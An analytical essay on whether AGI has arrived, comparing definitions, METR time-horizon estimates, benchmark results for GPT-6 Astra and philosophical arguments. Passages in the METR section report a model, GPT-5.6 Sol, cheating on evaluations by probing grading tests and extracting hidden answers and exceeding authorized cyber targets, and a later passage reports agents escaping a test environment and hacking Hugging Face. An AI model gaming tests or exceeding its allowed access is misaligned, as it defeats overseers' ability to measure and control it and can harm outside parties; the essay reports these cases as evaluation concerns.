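The measure has become less precise as models have improved. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore probably better to quote for the strongest models,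 since METR still has plenty of tasks of that length. Estimates can also change after they are made. Lee's figure of three hours for GPT-5 came after METR had added tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations.

Cheating is a second problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

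For example, suppose a model tries 20 tasks of the same length, solving eight honestly, cheating on five and failing seven. Its success rate is 65% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 53% if METR drops those attempts. The model's 50% horizon is therefore longer than these tasks under the first and third rules but shorter under the second.

Astra may cheat less than Sol. On cybersecurity tasks that were difficult or impossible, OpenAI found that Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and staying within a target is not quite the same as solving a task honestly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

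Critics doubt that the horizon is a good guide to real work at any success rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR agrees with much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the human times it uses are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and because models do worse on messier work. It also expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

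A model that can do tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could has clearly improved at something useful, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's measure is almost uninformative. But we can't use the measure to decide whether a model is an AGI, because METR tests too few kinds of work and nobody has given a convincing reason to draw the line at eight hours, a month or a year.

### Economically valuable work

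OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests the kind of work that the definition of AGI in the company's charter refers to. It has realistic assignments from 44 occupations, and professionals judge whether the model's work is as good as that of an experienced person in the field. But OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models against one another on GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking doesn't show whether either model beats people, but it makes it harder to argue that Astra was the first model to meet the charter's threshold, because Sol has the better claim on this test.

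OpenAI published other results for professional work. The last column gives the best score for a rival model in OpenAI's own tables.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
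| AutomationBench | Business processes with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

Astra scored higher than Sol on all four benchmarks and more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench. The tables don't include human scores, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people. An office worker might score far more or far less than 41.4% in the same time.

The broadest index, from Artificial Analysis, combines many tests into one score. Astra got 61.2, barely more than Sol's 60.9. Three of Anthropic's models scored higher, the best with 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its general level of ability should probably say the same of those models, some of which came out earlier. An argument that Astra in particular is an AGI has to be based on the things it did best, such as unfamiliar games, mathematics and operating a computer.

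OpenAI's choice of which scores to publish also favored the model. According to Live Science, a draft sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best run. This fits its stated policy of reporting the highest score at any effort, but a customer who uses one setting for all tasks won't get the best score on each.

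*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, describes early trials of the model on practical jobs. It calls Astra a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour and can train other models, label data, repair whole systems and direct a team of other agents. At that price, Astra would easily meet the cost condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which allows an AGI to cost up to five times as much as a person. If the newsletter is right, Astra also passes Nilsson's test for one occupation. However, Huxiu notes that nearly all the favorable examples came from people with early access or a business relationship with OpenAI.

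The charter also requires autonomy, which is hard to score. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the same task, to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. Sol worked for more than 13 minutes without a word and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Sol was far more autonomous if the measure is how long a model works without help, but most people would rather have an assistant that asks, as Astra did.

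Running a business tests judgment over a longer period. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco on its own. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved leave requests too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Almost all of that time was before Astra's release, so a newer model might do better. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an article in Marcus's newsletter that also predates Astra, cites evidence that only a minority of companies report meaningful returns from AI, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with general intelligence. That argument is weaker than it looks, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, however good it is. The article also makes a more careful claim, that good benchmark scores are a necessary but not sufficient sign of general intelligence.

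### What later models changed

By November, progress in robotics had brought the coffee test closer. *Alan's ASI indicators*, a running list of AI milestones, describes Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which can tie a bow on a gift box and serve food with tongs. *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)* gives Gemini's success rate at packing pastries as 100%, up from 5%. One model controlled the hands and arms while a second kept track of the work. If the two models made coffee in a stranger's kitchen, people would have to decide whether they count as one system. Metaculus tried to settle that question by requiring a "unified" AI.

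Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month and reported that Claude now wrote over 90% of the changes to its core code, with human guidance. This is better evidence than a benchmark score that an AI can do a real job, because the company depends on the code. But work done with human guidance may not meet a definition that requires autonomy. To meet the AI Futures Project's standard for an automated coder, Anthropic would also have to be willing to lose all its human programmers rather than lose the AI.

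OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra but abandoned the release over safety concerns, according to Live Science. The strongest existing system may therefore be one that outsiders can't test. Altman forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of this month. If OpenAI doesn't release such a system, AGI Society and METR would need access from the company to check his judgment.

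## Whether the answer depends on the definition

The nine ways of judging whether an AGI has arrived give different answers for the AI of December 2026, and several give no answer.

| Case | What it measures | Threshold | Judge | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's milestone chart | Gaps between major events | None | Whoever picks the events | Never tested, since it names no final event |
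| Kurzweil's computing scale | Computing power made in a year | A billion times all human brains | Anyone with prices and an estimate for the brain | Not met |
| Kurzweil-Kapor bet | Passing for human in two-hour typed interviews | Fooling two of three judges and ranking level with two of three foils | Three judges chosen by a committee | Never tested |
| Two Metaculus questions | Conversation, knowledge, problem solving and action | One system passes all four tests on a list | The developers or a panel | Never tested in full |
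| Expert surveys | Work, compared with human workers | For example, every task done better and more cheaply | Nobody, or a majority of the panel | Not met |
| OpenAI-Microsoft clause | Valuable work or, reportedly, profits | Most such work, or about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, later an expert panel | Never tested, and dropped in April |
| Hendrycks's ability score | Ten mental abilities | 100% | Hendrycks's group | Not met by GPT-5 (57%), and no newer scores |
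| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficiency in unfamiliar games | The median person who finished each level | ARC Prize | Met by Astra with OpenAI's adapter, not met with the standard harness |
| Claims for GPT-6 Astra | General ability | None stated by Brockman or Huang | The speaker | Met according to them, not met according to Marcus |

Only ARC-AGI-3 has produced a pass, and the foundation that runs it doesn't count the pass as AGI. The bet, the Metaculus questions and the contract have no verdict because nobody has carried out the whole procedure. The definitions in the table therefore disagree less than they seem to. Two definitions conflict over a system only if it meets one and fails the other, so a definition that nobody has applied to Astra doesn't yet conflict with any claim about it.

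Some people think the remaining disagreement is only about what "AGI" means. Others think general intelligence is a real property that a test can miss, or that no threshold is worth putting a date on.

### Barring the word

If people who argue about AGI merely mean different things by it, they can fix a definition and let the facts decide. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses an example of this from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once the meaning is fixed, nothing is left to argue about.

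Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bars the word and asks them to state their disagreement without it. If two people who argue about whether a man is a murderer still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, their dispute is about facts. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else, which would make their dispute verbal. If each side has its own definition, they can replace the word with numbered terms, such as "planet-1" and "planet-2", and check whether they disagree about what either term applies to.

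Greg Brockman and Toby Walsh differ over Astra. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Brockman said before Astra's release that AGI would still be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". We can call these two standards AGI₁ and AGI₂.

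| Claim about Astra without the word "AGI" | Brockman | Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| It fails at some trivial things that a child can do | Could accept this, since he expected AGI to be jagged | Is almost sure of it |
| It matches every human mental ability (AGI₂) | Has not claimed this | Doubts it |
| It can do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer (AGI₁) | Seems to think it can, or nearly | Has not said |

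Brockman and Walsh may well agree about the first two claims, and to that extent their dispute is only about words. They could still disagree about the third. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in a computer-use test and 41.4% in a business-process test, so "almost any" looks too strong. Someone could therefore accept Brockman's definition and still think he is wrong about Astra.

Brockman's dispute with Gary Marcus is more clearly about facts. According to R&D World, Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and argued that the gains from making them larger had begun to fade, while Brockman expected years of research to pay off in the next model. They can state this disagreement without mentioning AGI. Progress since then favors Brockman, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size. Chalmers points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal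 dispute or a factual one, depending on who is arguing and what they already agree on, and this is true of "Astra is an AGI."

Even with a fixed definition, the facts don't always settle whether an AGI has been made. People who agree to define AGI as human-level efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games would still have to agree on what the model may remember between moves.

Verbal disputes sometimes matter. Chalmers notes that people can't set a word aside when a law, a contract or a promise depends on it, or when it has strong connotations, as "torture" does. OpenAI's charter still contains a promise to help a rival that comes close to AGI, so the meaning of the word could affect what the company has to do. The connotations may also be worth money, as Walsh said OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

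### A real property with fallible tests

Two badly made thermometers can give different readings for the same pot of water, but the water still has a temperature. If general intelligence is like temperature, a test can be wrong about whether a machine has it, and choosing a different test as the definition doesn't change whether the machine has it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models were already AGI. A single model could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, handle text and images, and work in dozens of languages. It could also do a new task from a description or a few examples. This last ability matters most to their argument because it distinguishes language models from narrow systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose tasks engineers had to choose in advance.

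They compared these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general. The comparison suggests that a breakthrough may be easier to date in hindsight. It also shows how much the definition can matter, because ENIAC was first only if a computer has to be both general-purpose and electronic. Konrad Zuse's Z3 ran programs in 1941, but it used electrical relays.

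Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, counted the claim that AGI had arrived among many premature announcements, and gave the example of Marvin Minsky, who apparently believed in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered critics who think that a general intelligence must manipulate symbols by the rules of logic. They wrote that if a machine passes a good test without being built that way, the critics are wrong, and that if the test isn't good enough, people should improve it.

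In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence that they considered:

1. basic literacy and adequate conversation;
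2. gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
3. revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because few people reach it. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the third level no longer looks out of reach.

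Chen and colleagues' best argument is that we should judge machines as we judge people. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues think many objections to machine intelligence rest on a double standard. Critics object that models invent facts, though people have false memories, and that models have no bodies, though the physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move. Critics also object that models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year.

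The chess example works if the question is how well the two masters play, but not if it is how quickly they could learn another game, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. On Daily Nous, the news site that published *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers also criticized the comment by Chen and colleagues. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for physical abilities as biased toward humans.

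The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that any amount of behavior could prove that an AI has human-level intelligence. He argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular if these are just the tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would wrongly include pyrite (fool's gold). In his view, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and skill at mathematics or language is only a result of it.

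In his main argument, Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good a conjurer's tricks become, we know they aren't real magic, because we know what kind of methods conjurers use. Feser says we likewise know that computers process symbols according to their physical form and not their meaning, so better programs and more data can only make the illusion of intelligence more convincing.

The comparison with gold doesn't help Feser much. Gold is almost four times as dense as pyrite, so anyone with a scale and a cup of water can tell them apart. If some test can also tell real intelligence from simulated intelligence, we can run it. If no test can, knowing which one a machine has won't help us predict what it will do. The comparison with a conjurer is also poor, because a conjurer who seems to saw an assistant in half hasn't cut anybody, while a machine that seems to prove a theorem has produced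 a proof that mathematicians can check and use.

A reader of Feser's blog asked how people learn what words mean, since they too have only sounds, gestures and other physical signals to learn from. This is a hard question for Feser because brain cells also seem to respond to physical signals and not to meanings. He can answer that human thought isn't wholly physical, but then he and his critics disagree about the human mind, and no test of Astra will settle that.

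Agüera y Arcas holds almost the opposite view of intelligence. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he defines it as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and concludes that language models have intelligence rather than imitate it. He and Feser could agree about every output of a model and still disagree about whether the model understands anything. Their dispute looks verbal, but it may fall under an exception Chalmers allows for words that express very basic ideas, because people may have no simpler words in which to state a real disagreement. Feser could say that "meaning" is such a word.

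Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, made a better objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. He argued that the way something came about is evidence too. In a grocery store, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making things that only look like fruit. Similarly, he thinks it is reasonable to trust good answers less when they come from a machine that engineers built to produce them.

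Suppose 90% of competent lawyers pass an exam and only 1% of incompetent people do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person is competent by 90. But if a third of incompetent machines also pass, because they have trained on thousands of similar questions, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is competent by less than three. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat every difference between the standards for machines and for people as a bias.

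The suspicion that a machine only imitates intelligence should fade as the tests get harder to fake. Someone who has eaten an apple and grown a tree from its seeds has no reason to suspect that the apple was plastic. Maudlin would not draw the same conclusion about machines because, like Shannon and McCarthy, he thinks a table of stored replies could converse without intelligence. But success at new problems, such as private games that nobody could practice, makes copying a much less likely explanation.

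The comparison with temperature has a more serious weakness. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. If two working thermometers in the same pot disagreed that much, we would conclude that they were measuring different things. In people, mental abilities correlate strongly enough for "general intelligence" to be a useful name for what they share. Machines may have no single property like this, even if each of their abilities is real.

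### No threshold worth dating

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a date is a mistake. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world almost at once. They expect neither from AGI. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, so they see no reason for anyone to change plans on the day a company declares AGI.

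They also find a fault in each usual definition of AGI. A definition based on effects, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the economy as much as the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients. A definition based on what happens inside the machine, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, is very hard to check. A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful.

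Some apparent thresholds come from how tests are scored. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe tests of five-digit arithmetic in which small models get everything wrong and models above a certain size get most answers right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The ability grows smoothly, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes the growth look sudden.

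Goertzel, who chose the name AGI for his book, told Musser that "The human level is an arbitrary point". He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is the maximum possible, so machines should pass our level and keep improving. Sam Altman said shortly before Astra's launch that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

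Even if human level is an arbitrary point on the scale of machine ability, it matters to people because an employer can replace a worker once a machine does the job as well for less money. It may also matter for the machines' own progress. If Good was right, improvement speeds up when machines become better than people at designing machines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such self-improvement could have some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. But they argue that the usual definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, and that either AGI or self-improvement could come long before the other.

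Some thresholds have also led to action. Business Standard reports that Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI responded by limiting Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users. Brockman's remark about the AGI era had no such consequence, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the term "AGI" but not about thresholds in general.

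Their argument also relies on distinguishing a system's capability from its power. They say capability belongs to the system, but people decide how much power to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had decided to give them that power. If capable systems can sometimes take power, the date when they become capable matters more.

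### Clear cases without a sharp date

A vague word can have clear cases on both sides and no exact boundary. Suppose Tom was 1.50 meters tall at 12 and is 1.90 meters tall at 18, and people put the minimum for a tall man anywhere between 1.80 and 1.86 meters. If he grew six centimeters a year through that range, people could have disagreed for about a year over whether he was tall. Nobody can name the day he became tall, but he clearly wasn't tall at 12 and clearly is at 18.

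Some philosophers think that even "tall" has an exact boundary, which nobody can know. Chalmers replies that this would make no difference to an argument about whether Tom is tall. People who agree that he measures 1.83 meters have nothing left to discover about his height, so they are still arguing only about the word.

Chen and colleagues also rely on the fact that a vague word can have clear cases. They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they hold that a human clearly has it and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan as saying that AGI is here but that "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". Sloan may be wrong that AGI is here, but his two claims are consistent.

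How long the unclear period lasts depends on how far apart the definitions are and how fast machines improve. Suppose one definition requires an AI to do tasks that take a person a week, and another requires tasks that take a year, which is about fifty times as long. After an AI meets the first definition, the length of the tasks it can do has to double between five and six times before it meets the second. If each doubling takes four months, people will disagree for slightly less than two years. If each takes a year, they will disagree for more than five and a half years.

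It has been unclear for more than three years whether AGI has been made. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the models of 2023 as AGI, while no system that Hendrycks's group has scored comes close to the group's standard for AGI.

### Definitions whose dates come in order

The date of AGI depends on the definition, but it isn't arbitrary. Suppose that every system that meets a strict definition *S* also meets a weaker definition *W*. The first system to meet *S* then meets *W* as well, so *W* can't have a later date:

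*T*(*W*) ≤ *T*(*S*)

Chalmers's three levels of machine intelligence are points on a single scale, so AI++ (superintelligence) can't arrive before AI (a machine at least as intelligent as an average human). This order stays the same whichever level we count as AGI.

The rule also applies to forecasts. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a machine will match the best expert in every field by 2030 must give at least a 30% chance that one will match the median expert in every field by then. As a group, the AI researchers broke this rule when they forecast that every job would be automated 69 years later than every task.

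A single result can therefore show whether a system meets several definitions. A system that meets a strict definition also meets every weaker one that follows from it, so a system that fails a weaker one fails the strict one too. Walsh could use this to argue that a system that makes one childish mistake fails every definition that requires all human mental abilities. The mistake wouldn't show that the system fails Brockman's definition, which allows for jagged abilities.

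Many pairs of definitions have no such order. For example, either part of the OpenAI-Microsoft clause could have been met first, because neither the charter's definition nor the profit test implies the other. A limit on cost can also break an order that seems obvious. A machine that equals the best experts at everything but costs fifty times as much fails the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even though that definition requires less ability. The rule also applies only to when suitable systems exist, not to when people find out.

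### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A bet needs a test that both sides accept in advance and that somebody will run. Sequoia, an investment firm, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The firm admits that this won't settle philosophical debates, and it wouldn't settle a bet either. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, agrees with Feser that no program can be intelligent, but still wants a practical task that critics and enthusiasts would both accept. People who agree on such a task can bet on it even if they disagree about what success would prove. They could also set aside part of the stake to pay for the test, so that a capable machine doesn't go untested.

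A law should name the ability that causes the problem. If legislators worry about attacks on computer systems, they can set a threshold for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A rule triggered by AGI could take effect too late, because a system might be very good at such attacks and still be unable to make coffee or write a decent screenplay. The threshold should be fairly low if a late warning would do much more harm than a false alarm. A contract that takes away an investor's rights may need a higher threshold, since a false alarm would be expensive. The contract also needs a judge who has no stake in the result.

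To plan, people need to know when particular effects will happen. A medical school deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know when machines will be able to read scans without supervision, and when hospitals and the law will allow it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption suggests that the second date could be many years after the first. A translation agency may face a similar decision much sooner. Neither would learn much from a single date for AGI, even an accurate one.

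Scientists don't need a threshold for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that AGI had arrived, but they still wrote that general intelligence should be judged on a scorecard with many dimensions rather than by a yes or no. A researcher who studies learning can use Chollet's measure of efficiency, and one who studies memory can use the tests on which GPT-5 scored zero. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Scientists can measure speed and originality separately.
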